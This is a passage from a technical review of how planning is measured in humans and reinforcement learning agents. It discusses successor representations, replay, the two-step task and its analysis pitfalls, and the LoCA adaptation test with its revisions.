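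The mixture fits the scores but doesn't explain how people succeed on a transition change. One possibility is replay. In the simulations of Russek and colleagues, the agent applied the temporal-difference rule to replayed steps as well as new ones. When it replayed a step, it used the best action available in the next state given the current rewards, even if it had originally taken a different one. This choice of action let it pass policy revaluation, given enough replay (10,000 steps).

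After the swap of L and R in the small environment, the agent replays the step from S to L, which updates the row for left at S toward the corrected row for L, with 0.9 for Y. Replaying the step from S to R does the same for right. With a step size of 0.1, the value of right exceeds that of left after seven replays of each step. An agent that replayed each step only three or four times would still choose left, so partial replay gives partial success when results are averaged over many people or games. After a reward change, M needs no replay.

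In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for replay by scanning the brains of 24 people as they played a two-stage game. The first-stage picture was a face and the second-stage pictures were scenes, or the reverse. During relearning, participants saw only the second stage, with three 30-second rests in between. A classifier trained on separate scans estimated how strongly brain activity during rest resembled the response to the first-stage category. The researchers discarded the first ten seconds of each rest to avoid leftover activity from the pictures just shown.

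People with stronger evidence of first-stage replay changed their choices more in the test (rank correlation 0.54, p = 0.007). In control blocks, where the rewards had not changed, the correlation was −0.13. Replay evidence was highest in the first rest period after a change and had fallen by the third, as the rewards became less surprising.

This supports a link between replay and revising a choice, but it is only indirect evidence about M. The experiment changed rewards but not transitions, and an agent with a good M would not need replay for that. A Q-learner with a replay buffer should show the same correlation. The correlation also comes from 24 people and does not show that replay caused the better choices.

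*Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) describes an agent that estimates every entry of M, its uncertainty about each, and how the errors in different entries are correlated. After every step, it revises all of these estimates with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating uncertain estimates from noisy observations. Because state 1 has always led to state 3, errors in their rows are correlated. When the agent sees that 3 now leads to 6, it corrects the row for 3 and also raises the expected number of visits to 6 starting from 1, without returning to 1. Like the 58 participants, the simulated agent handled reward changes well and transition changes partly, and it did so without any replay.

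The drawback is storage. For n states, M has n² entries, and the table of how those entries vary together has n² × n². That table holds 1,296 numbers for the six pictures in the experiment and 100 million for a maze of 100 squares. Replay instead needs a buffer and enough time. Geerts and colleagues don't claim to have ruled replay out, and they point to evidence for both mechanisms in the brain.

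The asymmetry may not require a successor representation. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, simulated the same experiment with a network that stores every picture in an episodic memory (a record of single events), together with its outcome and a running blend of what came before it. To evaluate a picture, the network averages the stored outcomes of similar moments, weighted by similarity. It reproduced the human pattern, along with results from two unrelated kinds of task.

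How people would learn M is also unsettled. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, note that researchers have mostly assumed the one-step rule without testing it. They used single-trial reaction times to compare it with eligibility traces, which pass each prediction error back to several recent states at once. Traces would let M form faster during training, but in a revaluation test they would help no more than they help a model-free learner.

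### A larger experiment with a different pattern

The newest and largest human test complicates the 2017 result. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, had 520 people navigate a ten-state environment online, either a virtual apartment with hidden cash or a virtual bar with drinks. Half were high-risk drinkers, because the researchers wanted to test whether M could account for addictive habits. Participants had 24 trials to learn the best of four paths. They then completed nine trials that started in the third of five stages, so they encountered a change without revisiting the start. Finally, they made five test choices without feedback.

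The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment succeeded at reward revaluation, including a variant in which the new reward appeared in a previously empty state on a path they knew. They did about as well at policy revaluation. They failed at transition revaluation, switching paths no more often than in the control condition (p = 0.86). The transition and policy results differ from those in 2017, when people adapted only partly to new transitions and did equally badly on policy changes.

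Musial and colleagues considered two explanations for this pattern. One is that participants plan but learn rewards faster than transitions, which the 2017 policy condition had seemed to rule out. The other is that participants use an M learned under a random policy, which would produce the same pattern for the reason shown by the exits from L. They may have formed such an M in the first four trials, which forced them to take each path once.

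The second explanation fit the data slightly better. On a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters, a version of random-policy M scored 141 and the planner 148, with standard errors of about 6 on each. Adding some model-free learning to the random-policy version lowered its score to 129, the best of all the models. Participants also answered faster after transition changes than after the other changes (529 milliseconds, against 576 for reward changes), which is hard to reconcile with a planner working through new routes. Still, the researchers devised the random-policy models after seeing the data, and they say that the results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

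In simulations of this environment, an agent with an ordinary M showed the expected profile only when it discounted the future steeply. With mild discounting, it failed every type of revaluation and so looked model-free. In the virtual bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely more on model-free learning than people did in the apartment, although the task had the same structure. A profile measured in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

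### Deep successor networks

A table with a column for every state is impractical when states are images. Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with neural networks. One network turns the image into a list of features, φ(s). Another predicts m(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that the agent will encounter from then on, for each action. The agent estimates the immediate reward as φ(s) · w, where w is a list of weights, one per feature. The value of an action is then m(s, a) · w, the same formula as before with features in place of states.

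"Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning" trained an agent in a small maze until it reached the goal reliably, then raised the goal's reward from 1 to 3. The agent then updated only its reward weights, w, and left its predicted successor features unchanged. Its value estimate for the best action at the start, far from the goal, quickly settled at the new level. A network that learns action values directly would have to propagate the change back from the goal through the maze.

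Kulkarni and colleagues' agent corrected a value faster, but a revaluation test also requires the agent to choose differently. The goal became more rewarding but stayed in the same place, so the best route did not change. They did not change any transitions, and on the unchanged mazes their agent did about as well as an ordinary deep Q-network.

Later work addressed the dependence on a single policy. In generalized policy improvement, which Carvalho and colleagues review, the agent stores predicted features for several learned policies. Given new rewards, it evaluates each action under each policy and takes the action with the highest value. If one of those policies took the exit from L to Z, the agent in the branching example would compute 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 for left and pass the test. When the new rewards are a weighted combination of those it trained on, the agent does at least as well as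 the best of its stored policies. This does not help with the swap of L and R, because every stored policy's predictions for S would still describe the old routes.

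## The two-step task and strategies that look like planning

A revaluation experiment yields little data per person. The castle experiment, for example, had only one test choice after each change. Daw, Gershman and colleagues avoided this problem in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011) by letting the rewards drift throughout the experiment, so that every trial included a small revaluation. Their two-step task became the most common way to measure how much people plan, and researchers have since given it to recurrent networks and language models.

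On each trial, a participant first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink state 70% of the time (the common transition) and to a blue state 30% of the time (the rare transition). Option B reverses these percentages. Each colored state offers two further options, and each of these four pays money with its own probability. The payoff probabilities drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, while the transition probabilities stay fixed. Participants knew all this except which first option usually led to which color.

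The measure is whether a participant repeats the first choice on the next trial. A simple model-free learner credits the first choice with whatever reward followed it. A planner instead updates the value V of the colored state it reached, and then works out what each first option is worth:

Q(A) = 0.7 V(pink) + 0.3 V(blue)

Q(B) = 0.3 V(pink) + 0.7 V(blue)

Suppose all values start at 0.5, the step size is 0.5, and each colored state has only one option. Both agents have just chosen A.

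| What followed choice A | Model-free values of A and B | Model-free choice | Planner's values of A and B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | stay | 0.675, 0.575 | stay |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | switch | 0.325, 0.425 | switch |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | stay | 0.575, 0.675 | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | switch | 0.425, 0.325 | stay |

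The two agents differ only after rare transitions. When A leads to blue and blue gives a reward, the planner switches to B, because B is more likely to lead to blue. In a statistical analysis of many trials, model-free learning appears as an effect of reward on repeating the first choice. Planning appears as an interaction between reward and transition type, meaning that the effect of reward reverses after a rare transition.

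Daw and colleagues had 17 people complete 201 trials each. Participants stayed more often after a reward (p < 10⁻⁸), and the interaction was also reliable (p < 0.00005). Fourteen of the 17 showed the reward effect, 10 showed the interaction, and 7 showed both.

To estimate how much each person planned, the researchers fitted a mixture model, in which a person's value for each first option is

Q = w · Q(planner) + (1 − w) · Q(model-free)

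and options with higher values are more likely to be chosen. A weight w of 1 means pure planning, and 0 means pure model-free learning. The median weight was 0.39, and the mixture fitted better than either strategy alone. But the model has only these two ingredients, so a person who did something else would still receive a weight between them.

### How a model-free agent can produce the planner's pattern

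In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a simplified version of the task, like those researchers were adapting for animals. Common transitions had a probability of 0.8, and each colored state had one option. One state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. A purely model-free agent showed a clear interaction between reward and transition, although its learning rule ignores transitions.

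The interaction arises from what the agent had learned before the trial. In a block where pink is the better state, A is the correct choice. A planner would repeat its choice after a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. The probability of getting one of these outcomes is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 after choice A, but only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 after choice B, so they mostly follow correct choices. A model-free agent usually makes the correct choice because it has already learned a high value for it, and for the same reason it tends to repeat that choice.

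Akam and colleagues removed the false signal by adding a term to the analysis for whether the previous choice had been correct. The interaction then vanished for the model-free agent and shrank by about a third for the planner. In the original task the false signal was tiny, so they did not think it cast doubt on the existing human results.

The error is easy to introduce by accident. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that it appears when the payoff probabilities are simply fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, and disappears when both are set to 0.5. It also shows that if the payoff probabilities of the two states do not add up to 1, planners stay either more often or less often after common transitions than after rare ones, whatever the reward. Feher da Silva and Hare advise researchers to simulate both kinds of agent on any new version of the task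 before testing people on it.

### A fixed rule in place of a plan

The corrected analysis does not detect an agent that treats the last trial's events as part of its current state. Akam and colleagues called one such agent "reward-as-cue". At the start of a trial, it distinguishes four situations, based on whether the last trial ended at pink or blue and whether it gave a reward. For each situation, it stores one value for A and one for B, both learned from reward alone.

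Suppose the last trial ended with a reward at pink. If the agent visits both states about equally often, the chance that pink is currently the better state is 0.8. Choosing A is rewarded with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 when pink is better, and 0.32 when blue is. Overall, A is rewarded with probability 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 61% of the time, and B is rewarded 39% of the time. Over many blocks, the agent therefore learns to choose A after a reward at pink. The same calculation gives the other three entries: B after no reward at pink, B after a reward at blue, and A after no reward at blue.

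If the agent chooses A, a rare transition takes it to blue, and it is rewarded there, then on the next trial it looks up "reward at blue" and chooses B, exactly as the planner does. It does this without working out or storing the fact that B usually leads to blue. Its values don't change when the rewards swap, because the same four entries are correct in every block.

This agent's choices differ detectably from a planner's because they depend only on the last trial, whereas the influence of earlier trials on a planner fades gradually. A second agent does not differ from a planner even in this way. It assumes the world is always in one of two hidden conditions, pink better or blue better, and updates the probability of each after every outcome. If the odds start even, one reward at pink raises the probability that pink is better to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. The agent then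 usually chooses the option that goes with the more probable condition.

In the simplified task, this "latent-state" agent earned as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar to the planner's even when the analysis covered several earlier trials. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by comparing how well each model fitted the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. They warn that real data sets are much smaller and that real strategies will not match any model exactly.

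The latent-state agent has a kind of world model, since it represents which state currently yields reward, but it doesn't predict where an action leads. Akam and colleagues compare it to the successor representation in this respect.

They thought it unlikely that such rules explained most of the human results, because people typically did only about 200 trials and had learned the structure of the task from instructions. This reasoning does not extend to animals, which often train for thousands of trials. In people, more training does not reliably change the balance between model-free and model-based control. In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019) gave 20 people 1,005 trials over five weekly sessions, and neither their mixture of strategies nor their earnings changed substantially.

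### Why planning earned almost nothing

If planning brings no more money than simple repetition, a participant has little reason to plan. In the simulations of Akam and colleagues, the best model-free agent won on 55.8% of trials of the original task and the best planner on 55.7%. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found the same lack of benefit across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness in choice, and traced it to five features of the design:

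- The payoff probabilities stay between 0.25 and 0.75, so the options differ little.
- They drift slowly enough for a model-free learner to keep up.
- Rare transitions send a planner to the wrong state on 30% of trials.
- Each colored state has two options, so both states usually contain a fairly good one.
- A win or a loss reveals little about the underlying probability.

A rough calculation shows that a planner has almost nothing to gain over a model-free learner in the original task. By the planner's formulas, the values of A and B differ by only 0.4 times the difference between the values of the two states. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, Kool and colleagues put the average gap between the best options of the two states at 0.27. The original task's range is half as wide, so the gap is about 0.13. Choosing the right first option therefore raises the chance of winning by about 0.4 × 0.13,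 or five percentage points, and a model-free learner already chooses it more often than not.

Kool and colleagues changed all five features. In their version, each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Each planet gives a single reward in points, which drifts quickly between −4 and +5. If a ship from the first pair flies to the red planet and earns a high reward, a planner will also choose the ship in the second pair that flies there. A model-free learner stores a separate value for each of the four ships, so it learns nothing about the second pair from that flight. Changing any one feature alone made little difference, but changing all five together made the simulated link between planning and reward about 230 times stronger.

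In an online test, 381 people did either the original task or the new one. The median planning weight was 0.27 on the original task and 0.48 on the new one. The correlation between planning weight and earnings was only 0.10 on the original task, compared with 0.55 on the new one. On the new task, a person with a weight of 1 would earn an estimated 1.25 points per trial, compared with 0.58 for a person with a weight of 0.

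Kool and colleagues think that people may plan more when planning earns more reward, but they acknowledge that the deterministic transitions or negative payoffs in their version of the task might have caused the increase. In this version, model-free and mixed learners no longer differ in their pattern of staying and switching, so the estimate of planning depends entirely on the fitted model. The design also does not exclude fixed rules. A planet that has just given a high reward will probably do so again, so an agent that includes the last planet and its payoff in its state could learn which ship to take next.

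### Planners with the wrong idea of the task

The mixture model can also make the opposite error and find model-free learning in agents that only plan. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated agents that planned on every trial but used an incorrect model of the task. In one agent's model, choosing a particular first option halved the value of whatever came next. Another agent learned much more from common transitions (a step size of 0.8) than from rare ones (0.2), as a person might if they thought rare transitions were accidents. The standard analysis classified both agents as part planner and part model-free learner.

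Suppose again that all of the second agent's values start at 0.5 and that the agent has just chosen A. After a common transition and a reward, pink rises to 0.9 and A leads B by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After a rare transition and a reward, blue rises only to 0.6, so B leads by 0.04. Averaged over the two kinds of transition, a reward favors staying by 0.06, and by the same arithmetic no reward favors switching by 0.06. This counts as model-free learning in the analysis, although the agent computes every choice from its model.

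Feher da Silva and Hare then tested 45 people on two versions of the task that kept the original probabilities but added a story explaining the rare transitions, one about magic carpets and the other about spaceships. The median planning weights were 0.76 and 0.79, about twice the 0.39 of the 2011 participants. Planning still earned almost no extra reward in these versions, so the payoff alone cannot explain why people plan.

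In the spaceship version, the small remaining effect of reward was about equally strong whether the next trial showed the same first-stage picture or a different one with the same meaning. A model-free learner should show the effect mainly for the same picture, so this points to a mistaken model of the task. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, concluded that well-instructed people show little, if any, simple model-free learning. *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023) reports that instructions that improved planning also made the task less effortful, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people avoid planning because it is tiring.

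Their conclusion has not fully held up. Researchers at the Autonomous University of Madrid gave the magic carpet instructions to 59 people, more than in either original group, and again found a mixture of strategies. Leaving out people who failed questions about the task did not change the result.

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022), by contrast, told participants nothing about the task's structure. In the first of their 300-trial sessions, 67 healthy volunteers behaved like simple model-free learners. By the third, only 10 of them showed evidence of planning. The experimenters then explained the task to some of them, whose planning increased strongly. Three models of planners with false beliefs fitted the choices people made without instruction worse than the standard models did. People therefore seem to use genuine model-free learning, at least when they have not worked out the task's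 structure.

Even these people had learned something about the transitions. In the first session they responded faster at the second stage after a common transition than after a rare one (399 against 514 milliseconds), so they were already anticipating where their choice would lead, but they did not use that knowledge to make the choice. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) reports a similar gap between knowing the transitions and using them to choose, based on recordings of mouse movements.

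Another objection is that people may plan whole sequences of actions. Someone who decides at the outset to choose A and then the left-hand option may, if rewarded, repeat both choices whatever transition occurred in between. This looks model-free in a table of staying and switching. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, attribute this argument to Dezfouli and Balleine, who held that what looks like model-free learning in people is really planning over such sequences.

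### Changes to the design

Some remedies are now routine. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, used both a detailed story and the corrected analysis, but still lists as a limitation that participants may have used strategies other than the two standard ones. A failure to find planning also needs careful interpretation. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of planning on a two-step task even in healthy people, but on a harder task, the board game four-in-a-row, it found differences in how far ahead people searched.

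To rule out fixed rules, Akam and colleagues proposed adding transition revaluation to the task by reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A leads mostly to blue. After a reversal, the rule "reward at pink, so choose A" gives the wrong answer, while a planner only has to update its transition probabilities. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues tested this on 42 volunteers, but the task was too complex for most of them, and explaining it did not help. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses an easier version in which a cue announces each reversal. The cue makes the task manageable but weakens the test, because an agent that remembers the last cue could handle both arrangements with a table of eight entries instead of four.

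## Local change adaptation regret: the setup and the measure

Van Seijen and colleagues cite the two-step task as their inspiration, but they went back to the older design, with one large change between training and test. This design is easier to run cleanly on an artificial agent than on a rat, because they could train the agent until its internal estimates stopped changing, then confine it to a small part of the environment, and switch off its learning during every test.

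### Why fast learning on one task is weak evidence

At the time, researchers commonly compared model-based methods by single-task sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to do well on one fixed task. An agent with a world model should need less than one without.

Van Seijen and colleagues object that many things besides a world model can shorten learning. An agent that explores well finds the reward sooner, and an agent that has learned which parts of its input matter needs fewer examples. Traditional model-based methods for small environments usually came with strong exploration strategies, so their large advantage over model-free methods didn't come from planning alone. Learning speed also gives little idea of how far an agent is from an ideal planner. The main benefit of a world model should appear when the agent reuses it for a second task, which a single-task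 comparison doesn't test.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) doubt that a model-based agent should always outperform a model-free one on a single task, since learning a policy directly is not necessarily slower than learning a model and then planning with it.

### Two terminals and a one-way passage

The local change adaptation (LoCA) setup has two tasks, A and B, in the same environment. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite sides of the environment. In task A, the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. In task B, the reward at T1 drops to 1, while the reward at T2 stays at 2. The reward is 0 everywhere else. An experiment has three phases, and the agent gets no signal when a new phase begins.

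| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only close to T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

Phase 1 lasts until the agent's values, model and policy have settled. In phase 2 the agent can learn that T1 now gives less reward, but a one-way passage keeps it in the area around T1, which later papers call the T1-zone. Every episode in this phase therefore ends at T1. Without the passage, the agent could leave the zone and return to T1 from farther away, and a model-free learner would then correct its earlier choices through ordinary experience. The passage serves the same purpose as devaluing a food away from the lever.

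If the programmer can set the state of the environment, a few lines of code around it can add the passage by putting the agent back where it was whenever an action would take it out of the zone. In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, van Seijen and colleagues put T1 at the top of the hill and T2 in the valley. Instead of putting the car back, they made every action close to T1 push it to the right, so that it always reached the top within a few steps.

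The change affects one reward, but it has to reverse the best action almost everywhere, or the test would show little. Whether it does depends on the discount. In task A, an agent that is d₁ steps from T1 and d₂ steps from T2 should go to T1 if

4γ^d₁ > 2γ^d₂, which is the same as d₁ − d₂ < ln 2 / −ln γ

With their discount of 0.97, the right-hand side is 0.693/0.0305, or about 22.8, so the agent should go to T1 unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T2. In task B the ratio of the rewards is again 2 to 1, but T2 has the larger reward, so the agent should go to T2 unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T1.

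The main test environment was a grid of 25 by 4 cells. A simplified version is a corridor of 25 cells with T1 at one end and T2 at the other, 24 steps apart. In task A, even from the cell next to T2, walking 23 steps to T1 gives a discounted return of 4 × 0.97²³ = 1.99, while stepping into T2 gives 2 × 0.97 = 1.94. T1 is therefore the better target from all 23 cells between the terminals. In task B, T2 is the better target from all of them except those in the T1-zone, where the agent has no choice. With a discount of 0.9, the 2-to-1 reward ratio would offset fewer than seven extra steps, and the best direction would reverse between the tasks in only seven cells in the middle.

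### Counting the extra training

The original version of the test scores only behavior in phase 3. The experimenter interrupts training at regular intervals and runs some test episodes on task B, each starting roughly halfway between T1 and T2. The agent doesn't learn during these episodes. The top-terminal fraction, f, is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches T2 within a time limit. On the grid, the experimenters ran ten episodes per test, each with a limit of 40 steps.

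The regret adds up the shortfalls from a perfect score:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

Here fᵢ is the top-terminal fraction at test i, counting from i = 0, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. The LoCA regret is the regret after training in phases 1 and 2.

Suppose Δ is 500 and the agent reaches T2 in none of the ten episodes at the first test, in 2, 5 and 9 episodes at the next three tests, and in all ten from then on. Its LoCA regret is (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) × 500 = 1,200 steps. An agent that fails in every episode at the first test and succeeds in every episode from the second test on has a regret of 500. An agent that goes to T2 every time at the first test, before any training in phase 3, has a regret of 0, which van Seijen and colleagues treat as ideal model-based behavior. The sum is finite only if the agent eventually succeeds every time, so for an agent that never does,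 the experimenter has to stop counting at some point.

The measure counts experience, not computing time, so the time an agent spends planning between steps does not add to its regret.

### What tabular learners scored

Van Seijen and colleagues first tested agents that store everything in tables, because a nearly ideal planner of that kind is easy to build. Their strongest agent learned the transitions and rewards and ran value iteration on them at every step, repeatedly recalculating the value of every state from the values of its neighbors. A second agent learned the same world model but updated only the value of its current state at each step. The model-free agents were Q-learning and Sarsa(0.95), a relative of Q-learning that passes credit back along the path just taken.

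They also handicapped some agents. They imitated a poor representation by adding a random variable that multiplied the number of states but had no effect on rewards or movement, and poorly chosen settings by cutting the step size to a tenth. The table gives the regret in thousands of training steps, averaged over ten runs. "From scratch" means learning task B without phases 1 and 2.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret | Relative gain |
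|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration on a learned model | 7.29 | 0.00 | ∞ |
| The same, 5 times as many states | 32.98 | 0.00 | ∞ |
| The same, a tenth of the step size | 78.79 | 0.00 | ∞ |
| One value update per step on a learned model | 10.25 | 1.72 | 3.45 |
| The same, 10 times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 | 3.16 |
| The same, a tenth of the step size | 84.83 | 1.87 | 26.27 |
| Sarsa(0.95) | 30.09 | 14.92 | 1.17 |
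| The same, twice as many states | 56.80 | 26.30 | 1.25 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 | 1.00 |

The first column shows why single-task learning speed misleads. Sarsa(0.95) scored 30.09 from scratch and the value-iteration agent with five times as many states scored 32.98, so a comparison on one task would rate them about equal. After a local change, however, Sarsa(0.95) needed nearly 15,000 more steps, while the value-iteration agent needed none. The value-iteration agents score 0 even with a handicap because it only slows model learning, and the first two phases give them enough time to finish learning the model.

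The agent that makes one update per step also has an accurate model by the end of phase 2, including the new reward at T1. Its regret is above zero because it visits only the T1-zone in phase 2 and updates values only there. Its stored values elsewhere still reflect a reward of 4 until it revisits those states in phase 3. The LoCA regret therefore depends on how fully an agent uses its model as well as on whether it has one. With ten times as many states, this agent did slightly worse than Sarsa(0.95), which has no model (15.67 against 14.92). A regret between zero and the model-free scores therefore doesn't show how close an agent is to being model-based.

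The last column measures how much an agent benefits from the first two phases. An agent's gain is its regret from scratch divided by its LoCA regret, and its relative gain is that gain divided by Q-learning's. Q-learning's gain is 68.25/39.52 = 1.73. With one update per step, the gain is 10.25/1.72 = 5.96, so the relative gain is 5.96/1.73 = 3.45. Van Seijen and colleagues interpret a relative gain well above 1 as a sign that the agent learned something in the first two phases that it could use in task B.

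A large relative gain can also come from slow learning. When the one-update agent's step size is cut to a tenth, its LoCA regret rises only from 1.72 to 1.87, but its relative gain rises from 3.45 to 26.27 because learning from scratch takes eight times as long. Starting values also affect the relative gain, since they change the regret from scratch but not the LoCA regret. All the tabular agents therefore began with equally optimistic estimates.

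### What the reviewers objected to

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by van Seijen and colleagues could imagine a planner that adapts slowly because it uses small step sizes, and a model-free agent that adapts very fast, such as "The Brute", a program that memorizes sequences of actions and their returns. The tabular results answer the first concern, since the planner still had no regret with a tenth of the step size, but the second is harder to dismiss. In their published reply, the researchers conceded the point, since the regret is mainly meant to identify useful behavior, not the process that produces it.

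The third reviewer worried that the top-terminal fraction gives no credit to an agent that adapts quickly but ends up slightly below optimal, and that it might give full credit to one that visits every cell before stepping into T2. The researchers answered that the time limit, set at about 90% of the average time an optimal policy needs, prevents both problems. That percentage doesn't fit the 40 steps they report for the grid. From the middle of a grid 25 cells long, the best route to T2 takes roughly a dozen steps, so an agent could take three times as long as necessary and still score a full success. A limit that was actually below the optimal average would make many perfect runs count as failures.

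The same reviewer thought that adding random variables to a table tests very little, because a table can't learn to ignore them and so just needs more data, which a long enough phase 2 will supply. The researchers replied that a longer phase 2 is enough only for agents that plan fully. Sarsa and the one-update agent still did worse with the extra states, and more time would not have helped them, because they see only a small part of the environment in phase 2.

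Reviewers also found the tasks too simple and doubted that anyone could easily build a T1-zone into a harder one, since an Atari game, for instance, has to restart from its beginning. The researchers replied to the first complaint that the deep agent MuZero did not get close to zero regret even on Mountain Car, and they saw no reason to expect better on anything harder. That argument works for a failure, but a perfect score on a 25-by-4 grid is weak evidence of how the same method would do in a large environment, where value iteration at every step takes far too much computation. The fourth reviewer pointed out that an agent with zero regret might need so much planning that it would be too slow to use.

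Another criticism, from the second reviewer, was that the ideal agent can predict the outcome of any sequence of actions, whereas people look only a limited number of steps ahead and often plan with a mistaken model, as research on muddled models in the two-step task had shown. A person who planned with a slightly wrong map would not count as an ideal planner by the ideal agent's standard. The senior reviewer who recommended the paper by van Seijen and colleagues was persuaded mainly by its demonstration that an agent can use a model without having the properties people expect from model-based algorithms.

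### The 2022 version

Wan, van Seijen and colleagues kept the two terminals, the rewards and the T1-zone but changed the measurement. They had three criticisms of the original.

The regret depended on choices unrelated to planning, especially the time limit and where test episodes start. A longer limit or a starting area closer to T2 could change it considerably.

The regret also failed as a measure when actions had random outcomes. Even the best policy then sometimes ends at the wrong terminal or arrives late, so it cannot score 0. Suppose an optimal agent reaches T2 in time in 95% of episodes, with 500 training steps between tests. Each test then adds 0.05 × 500 = 25 steps to its regret, and because the sum never ends, the regret grows without limit.

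Their most serious complaint was that the size of the regret is uninformative beyond whether it is zero. In phase 2 the agent has to apply what it learns about the reward at T1 to places it hasn't visited recently. In phase 3 it can visit those places again, and almost any reinforcement learning algorithm improves when it does. How fast it improves depends on its representation and exploration as well as its model, so the size of the regret has the same confounds that made single-task sample efficiency a poor measure. Russek and colleagues had made a similar point in 2017, that algorithms differ in kind on revaluation tests regardless of how fast they learn.

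The new version compares an agent's average return, the discounted reward it collects per test episode, with the return of an optimal policy. Test episodes start anywhere in the environment and run in every phase. An agent gets one of three verdicts.

| Return in phase 1 | Return in phase 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Near optimal | Near optimal | Adaptive |
| Near optimal | Below that | Non-adaptive |
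| Below that, even after long training | Any | No assessment |

The third verdict exists because an agent that never learned to reach T1 might fail in phase 2 for reasons unrelated to adaptation. PlaNet, another deep planning agent, had already failed to learn Mountain Car in the 2020 experiments, so the researchers could not compute its regret.

In the corridor, excluding the T1-zone, an optimal agent collects an average return of 1.42 per episode after the change. An agent that still heads for T1 collects 0.71, exactly half. The return also penalizes slow routes without a time limit. From the middle cell, going straight to T2 gives a return of 2 × 0.97¹² = 1.39, and taking twice as many steps lowers it to 0.96.

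Phase 3 is now optional, but it helps diagnose a failure in phase 2. If the agent still performs poorly after long training on all of task B, it may be unable to learn task B. Or its designers may have assumed a fixed environment, for example by letting its learning rate shrink toward zero, so that it can't adapt to any change. Tuning may fix either problem.

Wan and colleagues tested three tabular agents with world models on the new version of the grid, where each action had a 25% chance of a random outcome. All three learned task A about equally fast, but only one adapted in phase 2. It had a one-step model and updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step, so the new reward could affect the values of states the agent hadn't visited. Of the other two, one updated only the current state and the other used a model that predicted two steps ahead. Sarsa also failed to adapt, but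 it collected more reward in phase 2 than the two model-based agents that failed, because it kept going to T1 for a reward of 1 while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Among agents that fall short of near-optimal performance, then, a higher return doesn't indicate more planning.

The revised definition of "adaptive" also has weaknesses. It sets no threshold for "near optimal". When choosing settings for their agents, Wan and colleagues usually required 90% of the optimal return in phase 1 on Mountain Car, and 80% in phases 1 and 3 on a task with images as input. The definition also allows "sufficiently long" training in phase 2, which on the grid was 50,000 steps. An agent could need all 50,000 steps to change its policy, rather than changing it as soon as it observed the new reward, and still count as adaptive. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial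 Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, accept the three verdicts but treat quick adaptation as a separate challenge.

Alver and colleagues also criticize the setup for using only fixed rewards and unchanging transitions, and they add two harder versions. In the first, every reward varies randomly around its usual value, so the agent learns little from a single reward of 1.5 at T1. The second adds a T1-zone that becomes slippery in phase 2, with a 20% chance of slipping on each step. This changes some transitions, but it isn't transition revaluation, because every path in the T1-zone still leads to T1 and the best policy outside it stays the same. An agent could therefore pass every version of LoCA without being able to handle a blocked path.

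LoCA is deliberately narrow. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), including van Seijen, insist that it is an analytical tool and not a benchmark. It tests whether a method can spread new information to parts of the environment it hasn't recently visited, and leaves out exploration and other forms of adaptation. It isn't meant to resemble a difficult real task that calls on many abilities. A high LoCA score is therefore no reason to prefer one agent to another for practical work, and ranking agents by their scores would misuse the test.

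### The successor representation on LoCA

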